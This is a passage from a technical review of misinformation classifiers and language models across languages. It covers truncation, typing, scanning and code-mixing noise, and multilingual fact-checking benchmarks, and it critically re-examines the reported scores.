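At 1.3 tokens per word, the 512-token window holds about 394 words, and at 3 tokens per word it holds about 171. A test described as using full articles may therefore use two thirds of an article in one language and little more than a quarter in another. This difference could explain part of any gap in scores between the two languages. Researchers could check this by shortening the articles in the first language until both versions lose the same share of text.

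The rate of 1.3 tokens per word is realistic for English, as Haroon's sample of ISOT averaged about 1.35 with XLM-RoBERTa. The rate of 3 illustrates what can happen in a language whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces. The rate also depends on the tokeniser. Mutasodirin and Prasojo (2024), in *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT*, used an encoder built for Indonesian and allowed for only about 10 percent more tokens than words. Developers can measure the rate for their own encoder by running its tokeniser on a sample of unlabelled articles.

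However, tokens per word can exaggerate the disadvantage. The Turkish word "evlerinizden" means "from your houses", so a Turkish article needs fewer words than its English translation. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the word count depends on how a program divides the text. It is better to compare the total number of tokens in each language's version of the same articles.

Multilingual encoders with longer windows, such as mmBERT (2025), can avoid most of this truncation. The article in the last row of the table needs a window of 1,800 tokens. But a longer window doesn't improve how well an encoder handles a language, and it can't restore text behind a paywall.

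A longer window can also expose new shortcuts. Haroon's 256-token window hid most of the difference in length between real and fake WELFake articles, but a model that could read the full articles might learn to use length as a clue. Developers who move to a longer window therefore need to repeat their cross-dataset tests.

### Which part to keep

When an article is too long to process whole, most programs keep the beginning. According to *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (2023), this works well when the important information comes first, but performance can fall sharply when that information is spread throughout a long document.

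Mutasodirin and Prasojo compared the alternatives on 13,448 Indonesian news articles, which averaged 323 tokens. They trained and tested an encoder on about 70 tokens from each article, chosen in different ways. The task was to identify the article's topic, such as sport or technology:

| Part kept | Macro-F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 0.786 | 92.4 |
| First 70 tokens | 0.778 | 91.9 |
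| Summary made of sentences chosen by people | 0.777 | 91.3 |
| First 35 and last 35 tokens | 0.776 | 91.9 |
| Summary written by a program | 0.767 | 91.0 |
| Middle 70 tokens | 0.742 | 89.7 |
| Last 70 tokens | 0.737 | 89.9 |

The opening did almost as well as the whole article, probably because reporters usually put the main facts first. The first 70 tokens overlapped with the human-chosen summary in 12,988 of the articles, and the last 70 did in only 1,401.

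The best way to shorten a text depends on the kind of text. Mutasodirin and Prasojo describe an English study by Sun and colleagues in which keeping the first 128 tokens and the last 382 worked best. *DocBERT* (2019) found that a shorter window reduced accuracy only slightly when sorting Reuters news but sharply on film reviews, where the verdict may not come until the last line.

These results are a poor guide to detecting misinformation, because they come from classifying topics and opinions. Most parts of a football report show that it is about sport. Using only the last 70 tokens of the Indonesian articles lowered accuracy by just 2.5 points. But the sentence that makes an article false can be anywhere in it, so cutting the article at a fixed point may remove that sentence.

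Developers can avoid discarding text by dividing an article into pieces and classifying each one, though this takes more computation. They then have to combine the scores. Averaging them can hide one false piece among nine true ones. Flagging the article if any piece looks false would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of true pieces, and its errors are independent, it would flag about 18 percent of true articles with ten pieces (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

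### When the label no longer fits the fragment

All these experiments assume that a fragment has the same label as the article it came from, which isn't always true. Suppose an article begins by reporting that a new drug halved deaths and explains in its last paragraph that the trial was in mice. The article is true, but without the last paragraph it would mislead most readers. Conversely, if a false article opens with three accurate paragraphs and invents a quotation in the fourth, a cut after the third leaves a true text labelled "false".

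Such labels can also distort training. When the input window cuts off the false part of an article, the model trains on an accurate opening labeled "fake". It can fit that label only by using a feature other than accuracy, such as the publisher's style.

Testing a classifier on fragments that keep the labels of their full articles measures how well it guesses the status of the whole article. That may be what a platform wants if readers can open the link. If readers will see only the fragment, people need to relabel the fragments. If 10 percent of the labels change, a perfect judge of the fragments would score only 90 percent against the old labels.

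Li, Wu and colleagues studied this problem in headlines with images. They collected 6,000 previews of real news articles and had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, compare the impression each preview gives with that of the full article. A preview counted as misleading if the difference substantially changed the nature or implications of the event. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

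The collection includes only previews on which two models agreed. Three people checked the test labels and found more than 94 percent of them correct. The collection was built so that half the previews are misleading, so it can't show how common misleading previews are. Most of the misleading ones had a local omission, such as missing background, so losing a single paragraph can be enough to mislead readers.

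Models that read both text and images often missed these omissions even when given the full article. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL caught 42 percent of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. The 235-billion-parameter version caught 76 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent. After training on the task, the smaller model caught 88 percent but wrongly flagged 16 percent. A classifier that receives only the preview has a harder task, because it can't compare the preview with the article.

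*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models on Chinese headlines that described the same event in different ways. Changing only the framing raised the average rating of how misleading a headline was by 0.33 to 1.06 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The higher ratings may well be right, since a headline can mislead when its article does not. But a headline-only classifier trained on article labels would learn to give a headline the same label as its article.

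Real news also leaves things out, so an omission alone is not a sign of misinformation. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort the omissions its detector identified. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of people affected, while real news more often left out complexity. A classifier that treats every omission as suspicious would therefore flag many real news articles, especially shortened ones.

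A program can try to recover the missing facts from other reports. *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that searches the previous seven days of mainstream news for the three articles most similar to the text. For each sentence in the text, a language model then writes a short phrase naming a fact that a retrieved article contains and the sentence lacks. The detector uses these phrases along with the text to reach a verdict. In one example, a text blames street protests on a mayor's speech, while the retrieved articles mention budget cuts and stalled union talks that led to the protests. Adding those facts changes the verdict from "real" to "fake".

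The researchers tested the detector on English texts from Twitter and fact-checking sites and on Chinese posts from Weibo. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading only the text | 71.1 | 78.5 |
| New detector without other reports | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| New detector with other reports but no missing-fact phrases | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| Full detector | 78.6 | 88.7 |

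BERT's published scores for the two English classes average 72.0, not 71.1, so the full detector's lead in English may be closer to 7 points than 7.5. Removing the other reports lowers the detector's score by 4.4 points in English and 4.3 in Chinese. This drop is a better estimate of what the missing context contributes, because some of the detector's lead comes from its design.

The English texts average only 1.4 sentences, so this method seems to help with very short texts. But Li, Jian and colleagues did not cut articles and try to restore the lost paragraphs. Their method also needs other outlets to have covered the event in the previous week. That may be reasonable to expect in English or Chinese, but a local rumour in a language with few news sites may have no such coverage.

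## Misspelt, scanned and romanised text

Romanised and code-mixed writing can differ as much from the standard text in an encoder's training data as misspelt or scanned text does, even though it isn't damaged in the same way. Only some of the evidence on how classifiers handle such text comes from misinformation classifiers, and the rest comes from tasks such as sorting film reviews, pupils' essays and customer messages.

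### How one typing error can change a verdict

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, traced how the encoder BERT handles a misspelt word. BERT's tokeniser looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary. If the word is missing, the tokeniser takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder. "Nature" is in the vocabulary and stays whole, but the typo "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e".

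The encoder then starts with three lists of numbers that it learned from other words, instead of the list for "nature". It adjusts each list using the surrounding tokens, which can partly correct the error. But the list that represents the whole text still changes, which changes the score.

A few typing errors should mostly affect articles that score near the threshold, which is usually 0.5. Suppose the classifying layer's weighted sum for an article is 0.2. The last step converts this into a score of 0.55, so the program outputs "fake". If a typing error lowers the sum to −0.2, the score becomes 0.45 and the verdict changes to "real". An article with a score of 0.99 has a sum of about 4.6, so the same drop of 0.4 would not change its verdict.

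Benamar and colleagues tested how much a misspelling changes an encoder's representation of a word, according to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025). They took 100 misspelt words from each of three French collections and compared the encoder's vector for each word with its vector for the correct form. The average similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, was only 0.19 for legal texts, 0.27 for emails and 0.39 for medical texts.

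### One headline in fifteen versions

Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, tested misinformation classifiers on such changes. They trained three encoders and two language models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, on political articles from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the articles, and eight people reviewed the labels. The encoders did better than the language models on held-out articles. RoBERTa had an F1 of 89.7, and Mistral, the better of the two language models, had 80.2.

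The researchers then edited a true headline about the CDC, the American public health agency. These are the labels for seven of the fifteen versions:

| Change | Headline | BERT and RoBERTa | DistilBERT | Llama2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CDC confirms new treatment effective against flu | Real | Real | Real |
| Words dropped | New treatment effective against flu | Fake | Fake | Real |
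| Words inserted | CDC rumor: new treatment might be effective against flu | Fake | Real | Real |
| Misspelling | CDC confirms nuw treatment effective against flu | Fake | Fake | Real |
| Words shuffled | Treatment new CDC confirms effective against flu | Fake | Fake | Real |
| Negation | CDC confirms new treatment not effective against flu | Fake | Fake | Real |
| Opposite verb | CDC denies new treatment effective against flu | Fake | Fake | Real |

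Raza and colleagues conclude that the language models handle altered text better, but the table gives examples rather than rates, and all fifteen versions come from one true headline. Llama2 and Mistral labelled every version "real", even when the edit reversed the meaning, as would a program that labels all text real.

The printed totals don't match the rows either. The totals are 14 correct answers for each language model and 10 for each encoder. If "real" is the right answer throughout, as the table shows, the rows add up to 15 for each language model, 10 for DistilBERT and 9 for each of the other two encoders.

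The encoders' answers are also hard to interpret. Calling the negated headline fake may be correct, and the "rumor" version makes a weaker claim than the original. The misspelling and the shuffling are more worrying because they kept every word of the claim but still changed all three encoders' verdicts. However, the training articles each had more than 150 words, so even the unedited seven-word headline was unlike them, and its scores may have been close to the threshold.

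To get rates, the researchers could have made the same edits to their 1,000 held-out articles and counted the changed verdicts. Sperduti and Moreo describe a measure of this kind from machine translation, the robustness percentage:

100 × (pairs of clean and noisy texts that get the same output) / (all pairs)

The percentage of labels that stay the same after an edit measures robustness only if the edit preserves the meaning. Llama2 and Mistral would score 100 on the headline, although two of the edits should have affected their answers. The percentage also needs to be reported with accuracy on both true and false articles, because a model that gives every article the same label would score 100.

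### Typing errors in other tasks

Kumar and colleagues measured how typos affect BERT on a general text classification task, deciding whether film reviews are positive or negative. They took 50,000 reviews, half for training and half for testing, and replaced random characters with those on neighbouring keys. BERT's F1 fell from 0.93 on the original reviews to 0.85 with 2.5 percent of the characters replaced, 0.79 with 5 percent and 0.62 with 10 percent.

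Those percentages are higher than they sound, because replacing 5 percent of characters alters about 23 percent of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵), far more than in most published news. Kumar and colleagues also added the noise before splitting the data, so BERT was trained on reviews as noisy as the test reviews. A classifier trained on clean articles would not have seen such misspellings before. At 22.5 percent, F1 was 0.41, worse than random guessing. That is strange for a model trained on the same kind of noise, and part of the decline may be due to failed training.

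Other results in Sperduti and Moreo's survey vary widely with the task and the model. In a 2007 experiment, older classifiers that sorted news by topic lost less accuracy than expected, even with errors in up to 40 percent of the words. In a 2021 experiment, RoBERTa lost 33 percent of its accuracy in text classification. The large language models in more recent tests also did worse on misspelt text, though GPT-4 was affected less than the others.

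Most of these tests used synthetic errors, which a program inserts at random. Ravichander and colleagues collected natural errors by asking people to retype questions without correcting their mistakes. Question-answering models lost accuracy on these questions too, but on average somewhat less than on questions with synthetic errors. People tend to repeat the same mistakes and abbreviations, which a model can learn. Tests with random errors may therefore overstate how much ordinary typing mistakes reduce accuracy.

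Misspelt text can be run through a spelling corrector first, but Sperduti and Moreo warn that correction can remove useful information, such as dialect or a word lengthened for emphasis ("goooood"). A misinformation classifier may also have learned to use spelling as a clue. If the fake articles in its training data came from carelessly edited websites, it could label a true report fake because of typing errors, or miss a false report whose spelling had been corrected.

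### Scanning errors

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. An OCR program confuses characters with similar shapes, whereas a typist's errors come from hitting neighbouring keys. One misreading can also lead to others. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, give the example of an OCR program that read a Chinese sentence meaning "The tortoise meditated" as "jet black box". A test with random typing errors is therefore a poor substitute for a test on scanned pages.

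Xu and colleagues used real scanning errors. They hired more than 20 people to copy out sentences from Chinese pupils' essays by hand and photograph them, then ran the photographs through two commercial OCR programs. A Chinese version of BERT, trained on clean sentences, had to spot three figures of speech. Each test had about 2,060 sentences, and the table shows F1:

| Figure of speech | Clean text | OCR with 3.4% errors | OCR with 6.1% errors |
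|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 0.864 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| Personification | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.777 |
| Parallelism | 0.735 | 0.697 | 0.659 |

BERT mostly failed by missing cases. With the noisier program, it found 29 of the 48 sentences with parallelism, compared with 36 in clean text, and its precision stayed about the same. A misinformation classifier might likewise miss fakes when scanning errors garble the words it relies on. It could also raise more false alarms if it associates garbled words with unreliable sites.

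Xu and colleagues trained the model on copies of the training sentences with simulated scanning errors, concentrating on the copies that changed the model's internal numbers most. On the noisier OCR text, F1 rose to 0.871, 0.817 and 0.753, recovering more than half of the drop in each task. Scores on clean text also rose.

#### Repairing the text first

Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tried to repair the text instead of retraining the classifier. Their program looks for replacements within two letter edits of a suspect word and scores each candidate c:

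s(c) = λ₁ log P(c) + λ₂ log P(previous word, c) + λ₃ log P(c, next word) − α × (number of edits)

The first three terms favour words that are common in the collection and often appear beside the same neighbours. The last penalises larger changes. The program replaces the original only if the best candidate scores higher by a set margin. For example, it changes "remdesivlr" to "remdesivir" but leaves the protein name "IL-6" unchanged.

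The researchers tested the program on 10,000 titles and abstracts of coronavirus papers. A word-weighting model, trained on clean text, sorted them into prevention, treatment and epidemiology:

| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.7732 |
| Text with simulated scanning errors | 0.7654 |
| The same noisy text after restoration | 0.7717 |
| Clean text passed through the program | 0.7721 |

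Restoring the text recovered about 80 percent of the loss, but the loss was under one point. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.0001 to 0.0122, so the true gain could be almost zero. The simulated noise was mild, with errors in about 7.5 percent of four-letter words and 5 percent of nine-letter words. Topics are also easy to recognise from damaged text. An abstract about treatment, for example, usually contains several words related to treatment.

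Hassan and colleagues also tested BioBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical text, on 103 abstracts with real extraction errors. Restoring the text did not clearly improve the results, and they infer that the encoder already tolerates mild noise. That is plausible, but they had no clean copies of these abstracts for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the errors had reduced accuracy. With 103 abstracts, a difference of several points could also go undetected.

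The program leaves words of up to three letters and tokens made up mostly of digits unchanged, and this caution is a drawback when the task is detecting misinformation. If a scan turns "not" into "nat", or "15 deaths" into "75 deaths", the error stays. Such errors wouldn't change an article's topic, but they could change whether it is true. The damaged text would then no longer make the claim that the fact-checkers had rated.

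### Page clutter and speech transcripts

Programs that download articles often also collect menus, cookie notices and picture credits. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2019 study of customer reviews and question answering in which adding or removing whole words harmed BERT's performance much less than misspelling words did. On that evidence, a few stray words should do little harm.

Page clutter is systematic, though. It often comes at the top of the page, where it takes up part of the input window. A menu of 100 tokens would use 39 percent of the 256-token window in Haroon's work. Clutter also varies from site to site, so it can reveal the publisher. A model that has learned from ISOT to link picture credits with fake articles might flag a true article only because the downloaded text includes a picture credit. Developers can check for this by adding the same clutter to true and false articles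 and counting how many verdicts change.

A spelling corrector would miss most errors in speech transcripts, because a speech recogniser usually outputs correctly spelled words even when they are the wrong ones. Ravichander and colleagues had three people read each question aloud and tested question-answering models on the transcripts. The transcripts reduced performance more than natural typing errors did, and RoBERTa's F1 fell by about 8 percent. In question answering, one wrong name can make a question unanswerable, so the loss for a misinformation classifier could be different. A video transcript also has no headline and often little punctuation, so it differs from a news article even when every word is right.

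### Code-mixed and romanised writing

Many people switch languages within a sentence or type their language in Latin letters. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), which introduces a collection of mixed Hindi and English, gives an example sentence with Hindi words such as "kal" (tomorrow) in Latin letters and the English words "office" and "traffic" in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. *Theedhum Nandrum@Dravidian-CodeMix-FIRE2020* (2020) reports that most comments in a collection of Tamil and Malayalam YouTube comments were in Latin letters, because English keyboards are easier to get.

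Research on misinformation in code-mixed text started late. The review *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* (2021) found no work on fake news in such text. Data can still be hard to get. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which deals with false answers from language models, used artificial Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) because its authors could not obtain natural questions and answers. They kept the Hindi grammar and replaced some content words, such as nouns and verbs, with English ones from a dictionary. The resulting text mixes the two languages but does not reproduce how people spell.

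A 2025 competition provides some direct evidence. Its first task, described by Subramanian, B and colleagues (2025) in *Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Dravidian Languages*, was to label social media posts in Malayalam, a language of southern India, as "fake" or "original". *CIC-NLP@DravidianLangTech 2025* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.853 with mBERT. Shanmugavadivel, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *KEC_AI_DATA_DRIFTERS@DravidianLangTech 2025*, report a macro-F1 of 0.97 with a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, and name code-mixing as one of the difficulties. A second task was to classify news articles as false, mostly false, partly false, half true or mostly true (V K, Vaidyanathan and Durairaj, 2025, *NLP_goats@DravidianLangTech 2025*).

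These scores show that a classifier can learn the labels of such a collection. However, a simple model may score 0.97 because the vocabulary reveals the labels, as it does in ISOT, and only tests on posts from other sources could show whether this is the case. A single score for a whole test set also does not show how well a classifier does on romanised posts.

#### PolyRoute: native script and Latin letters

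Khan and K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, report scores for the two kinds of writing separately, though their test has nothing to do with misinformation. A model reads a customer's message and sends it to one of three departments: billing, technical or other. The test has 322 messages in 12 languages, each in its usual script, and 156 code-mixed messages in Latin letters. A language model wrote them all. The table compares an English model and a multilingual one, neither of them trained on PolyRoute's own data, by accuracy in percent:

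| Messages | Number | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 28 | 32 | 89 |
| Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits, mixed with English) | 51 | 88 | 73 |
| Hindi | 27 | 44 | 56 |
| Hinglish | 58 | 74 | 79 |
| Spanish | 28 | 68 | 64 |
| Spanglish (mixed Spanish and English) | 47 | 94 | 87 |
| All 12 languages in their usual scripts | 322 | 61.2 | 77.3 |
| All code-mixed messages | 156 | 84.6 | 79.5 |

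The multilingual model beat the English model by 16.1 points on the usual scripts, a gap too large to attribute to chance. On code-mixed messages it trailed by 5.1 points, or eight messages, but that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.134). Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in about 13 percent of tests. This doesn't establish that the English model is better on code-mixed text, but the multilingual model's large lead did not appear there.

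The multilingual model's score on native script was a poor predictor of its score on the mixed form. The model scored 16 points lower on Arabizi than on Arabic, but 23 points higher on Hinglish than on Hindi. These groups are small and contain different messages, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Such differences arise partly because changing the script changes the tokens. The Hindi word for "not", नहीं, may appear many times in an encoder's training text. In Latin letters people write it as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi", and each spelling gives different tokens, which may rarely appear in that text with the same meaning. Khan and K S suggest that what the multilingual model learned about Hindi and Arabic may be tied to the native scripts in this way.

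English words in code-mixed text, by contrast, raise scores. A word such as "refund" can be enough to identify the billing department, even if the model can't interpret the rest of the message. After training on the routing task, the English model scored 96.2 percent on code-mixed messages but only 73.6 percent on messages in the usual scripts. A high score on code-mixed text therefore doesn't prove that a model can interpret the other language.

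#### Mixing languages and changing script

PolyRoute's Hinglish and Arabizi messages are both mixed-language and romanised, so they can't separate the effects of mixing languages from those of romanisation. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It tests nine language models on 2,619 factual questions in English and in 18 Indian languages. For 11 of the Indian languages, it adds a mixed version, with English content words in Latin letters and the rest in the native script.

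Accuracy was up to 50 points lower in the native languages than in English, but on the mixed questions it was within about 5 points of English. Romanising the native questions without adding English words helped much less, and the mixed versions beat both the native and the romanised ones by 10 to 20 percent. The English words seem to account for most of the gain, so a good score on text with plenty of English is weak evidence of accuracy on romanised text without it.

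English words in a mixed-language post may help less with classifying misinformation than with routing or factual questions. In a Hinglish post about a vaccine, words such as "vaccine" and "side effects" reveal the topic, but "nahi" ("not") may determine whether the post spreads a rumour or denies it. Measuring this would require the same labelled posts in native script, in Latin letters and in mixed form. Speakers of the language would need to type the last two versions as they would when messaging a friend, because automatic conversion gives each word only one spelling.

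## Language models judging claims in many languages

Large language models are trained on more text than the encoders in most of these experiments, in many languages, and they store many facts. Tests from 2026 show that they don't yet judge claims equally well in every language. *AfrIFact* (2026), which tests fact-checking in African languages, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did much better than the other models. Scores were still consistently higher in English than in the African languages, and most models did poorly in Wolof, Twi and Yoruba. The team wrote and labelled the health claims in English and then translated them, so differences in subject or labelling are unlikely to explain the gap for those claims.

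### Prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval

The simplest way to use a language model as a classifier is prompting. A developer writes an instruction, lists the permitted labels and adds the claim. The prompt can include several worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The model generates an answer, and a program looks for one of the labels in it. In *AfrIFact*, many models did little better than guessing with zero-shot prompts, and adding examples raised the score of one model, AfriqueQwen-14B, by up to 43 points. A low zero-shot score may therefore result from the model misinterpreting the task.

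Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled claims, as with an encoder. Updating billions of weights takes a lot of computing power, so developers often use LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

With retrieval, a program searches the web or a database of fact-checks for text related to the claim, ranks the results and puts the best few into the prompt. The model then compares the claim with this evidence and answers, for example, "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". This can settle claims that can't be judged from their wording alone, if the search finds the right evidence.

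### Frontier models as classifiers

*ProBel* (2026) compares prompted frontier models with a fine-tuned one on detecting propaganda in Arabic and English. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Best small open model in each language, prompted | 0.672 | 0.683 |
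| Fine-tuned model | 0.763 | 0.735 |

Gemini did no better than chance at detecting propaganda in Arabic, while GPT-5 did about equally well in both languages. The fine-tuned model beat them both and scored slightly higher in Arabic, so training on labelled examples helped more than using a stronger general model. These scores may not carry over to misinformation, because propaganda is defined by persuasion techniques, which true articles can also use.

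Frontier models have a much clearer lead on fake articles written by AI. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught 82 percent of the fakes that a language model had written from a direct prompt, GPT-5.1 caught 73 percent, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B caught 9 percent. When the fakes contained only minor misrepresentations, the three caught 55, 49 and 2 percent. These results cover only fakes, so they don't show how many true articles each model would flag, and they don't compare languages.

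The prompted models in BLUFF, the test in 78 languages, scored about 50 to 65 in macro-F1, where guessing would score about 50. They were all small open models with around 7 to 8 billion parameters, so BLUFF doesn't show how a frontier model would do in its low-resource languages.

### The same claims in eight languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of language better than most of the experiments described so far. It tested eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims were a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, and half were true.

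For each claim, the researchers took the model's score for "TRUE" as the next token and subtracted its score for "FALSE", without having it generate an answer. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low result.

Every model scored higher in English than in the other languages. The average gap was 0.046, but the two smallest models had gaps of 0.116 and 0.130. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B fell from 0.834 in English to 0.646 in Portuguese, which also uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation.

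A model may do badly in Arabic because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has when answering. To separate these causes, Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, on the numbers inside each model as it processed a claim. On Llama-3B's Arabic claims, the probe reached 0.871. Across the models, they attribute 0.026 of the average gap to weaker internal information and 0.021 to the final step that turns this information into an answer. However, the probe was trained on labeled claims, so it could also have used features that merely accompany truth in this dataset.

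They then tried to repair the final step without retraining the model. If h is the list of numbers representing an Arabic claim at one layer, the program replaces it with

(h − average for Arabic) × R + average for English

where R is a rotation that brings the Arabic claims as close as possible to their English versions. Suppose the final step looks only at the first number in each list, which is 2 for true English claims and −2 for false ones. In Arabic, true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The first number is 4 or 6 in both classes, so it doesn't help. Subtracting the Arabic average of (5, 5) and rotating by a quarter turn makes the first number 2 for the true claims and −2 for the false ones.

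Applying the real correction at up to three layers closed 75 percent of the gap on average and raised Llama-3B's Arabic score to 0.841. It also raised Mistral-7B's Portuguese score to 0.896, above the model's English score of 0.834, so it must do more than remove a language gap. The researchers chose the layers using labels that marked claims as true or false, which may have helped. The method needs several hundred translated claims in each language and access to the model's internal numbers, so most users of closed models such as GPT-5 can't apply it.

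### X-Fact: 25 languages and seven labels

*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) introduced a harder test with 31,189 short claims in 25 languages other than English. Professional fact-checkers rated the claims, and the dataset sorts their ratings into seven labels: "true", "mostly true", "partly true/misleading", "mostly false", "false", "complicated" and "other". Each claim comes with up to five pieces of evidence, often short search snippets that may not contain enough information to judge the claim.

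In *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). They prompted each model with seven examples and also fine-tuned it with LoRA. The training claims covered 13 languages. One test set had 3,826 claims in those languages, and another had 3,381 claims in 12 languages absent from the training set.

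All the scores were low, and the best was a macro-F1 of 0.34, for fine-tuned Qwen on Norwegian, a language absent from the training set. Qwen reached about 0.31 on Polish and Indonesian. German scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.25 across models and methods, and Spanish scores were similar. No model scored 0.13 or higher on Arabic, Georgian, Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi or Marathi. Picking one of the seven labels at random would score roughly 0.12, so the models showed almost no ability to judge claims in those six languages.

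Scores were higher in Polish and Indonesian than in German and Spanish, even though far more digital text exists in German and Spanish. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that a developer's official support for a language predicts success better than the amount of text does, since Qwen's developers list both Polish and Indonesian as supported. But Mistral scored below 0.13 in Arabic, which its developers list. The differences between languages may also come from the claims, because each language's claims are taken from its own fact-checking sites. These sites use the seven labels in different proportions, which affects macro-F1.

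Languages in Latin script generally did better than the others, though the researchers note that they can't separate the effect of the script from that of how each model's tokeniser splits it. Some of the gap also came from invalid labels. The instructions were in English and required an English label, but Mistral failed to give a valid one for 20 percent of the claims in both test sets, and it answered in Bengali on 325 Bengali claims. Llama failed on 6 to 7 percent, including 111 Bengali claims for which it returned nothing, and Qwen failed on less than half a percent. Comparing the model's scores for the permitted labels, as Ahmad and colleagues did for "TRUE" and "FALSE", would avoid this problem.

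A companion paper by Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025), *When Scale Meets Diversity*, compares these models with much smaller ones. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, with evidence supplied:

| Model | Training languages, same sites | Training languages, other sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, all weights trained | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, only the classifying layer trained | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
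| mT5 | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned with LoRA | 15.9 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, prompted | 14.8 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 14.0 | 13.3 | 12.9 |

XLM-RoBERTa, with 270 million parameters, scored more than three times as high as any of the language models. Its score fell 10 points on claims from other sites in familiar languages and only about 4 more on new languages, so much of the loss may come from the change of site. This comparison is rough because the sites covered only five languages.

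The large models' scores hardly changed between test sets because they were close to guessing on all of them. The labels may be part of the difficulty, since the line between "mostly false" and "partly true" is a convention among fact-checkers. XLM-RoBERTa could learn it from 19,079 training claims, but a prompted model had to infer it from seven examples. Adding evidence didn't reliably help. Fine-tuned Qwen did slightly better without it (16.9), while prompted Mistral fell to 8.5.

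Arabic claims aren't necessarily harder to judge. *FactNet* (2026) trained a larger XLM-RoBERTa on claims from another source and tested it on X-Fact, where it scored 0.44 in Arabic and 0.46 in Polish. These scores may not be comparable with the others. The results also include Vietnamese, which isn't among X-Fact's 25 languages.

### Judging claims against evidence

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, supplied two small models with much fuller evidence. For each of 190 claims per language, a program found a fact-checking article and removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. The models then judged the claim against the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent, including tests in which the program first translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English:

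| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | 58.4 |
| German | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| Greek | 24.7 | 46.8 |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Romanian | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5 | 42.6 |

These scores mainly measure how readily a model answers "refuted". None of the claims had the label "supported", and Shah counted only "refuted" as correct, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The German figures are also doubtful, because Llama's 70.5 percent corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 of the German claims were labelled "refuted".

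The effect of translation is more informative, because the claims and labels stayed the same. Llama gained 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian, so language accounted for much of its tendency not to refute claims. Shah attributes the remaining gap to context lost in translation, but it could equally arise because the English set contained different claims.

Shah also tested accuracy on damaged evidence. When a program altered facts in the sentences most relevant to the claim, Llama's English accuracy fell from 80.0 to 22.1 percent, and to 16.8 percent when the program altered more of them. Deleting relevant sentences was less harmful, with accuracy falling to 55.8 percent at the milder setting. A model that reaches the wrong verdict because the evidence was altered may still be comparing the texts correctly.

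### When the search finds the wrong evidence

Let p be the chance that the search finds the right evidence, a the model's accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. The accuracy of the whole system is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

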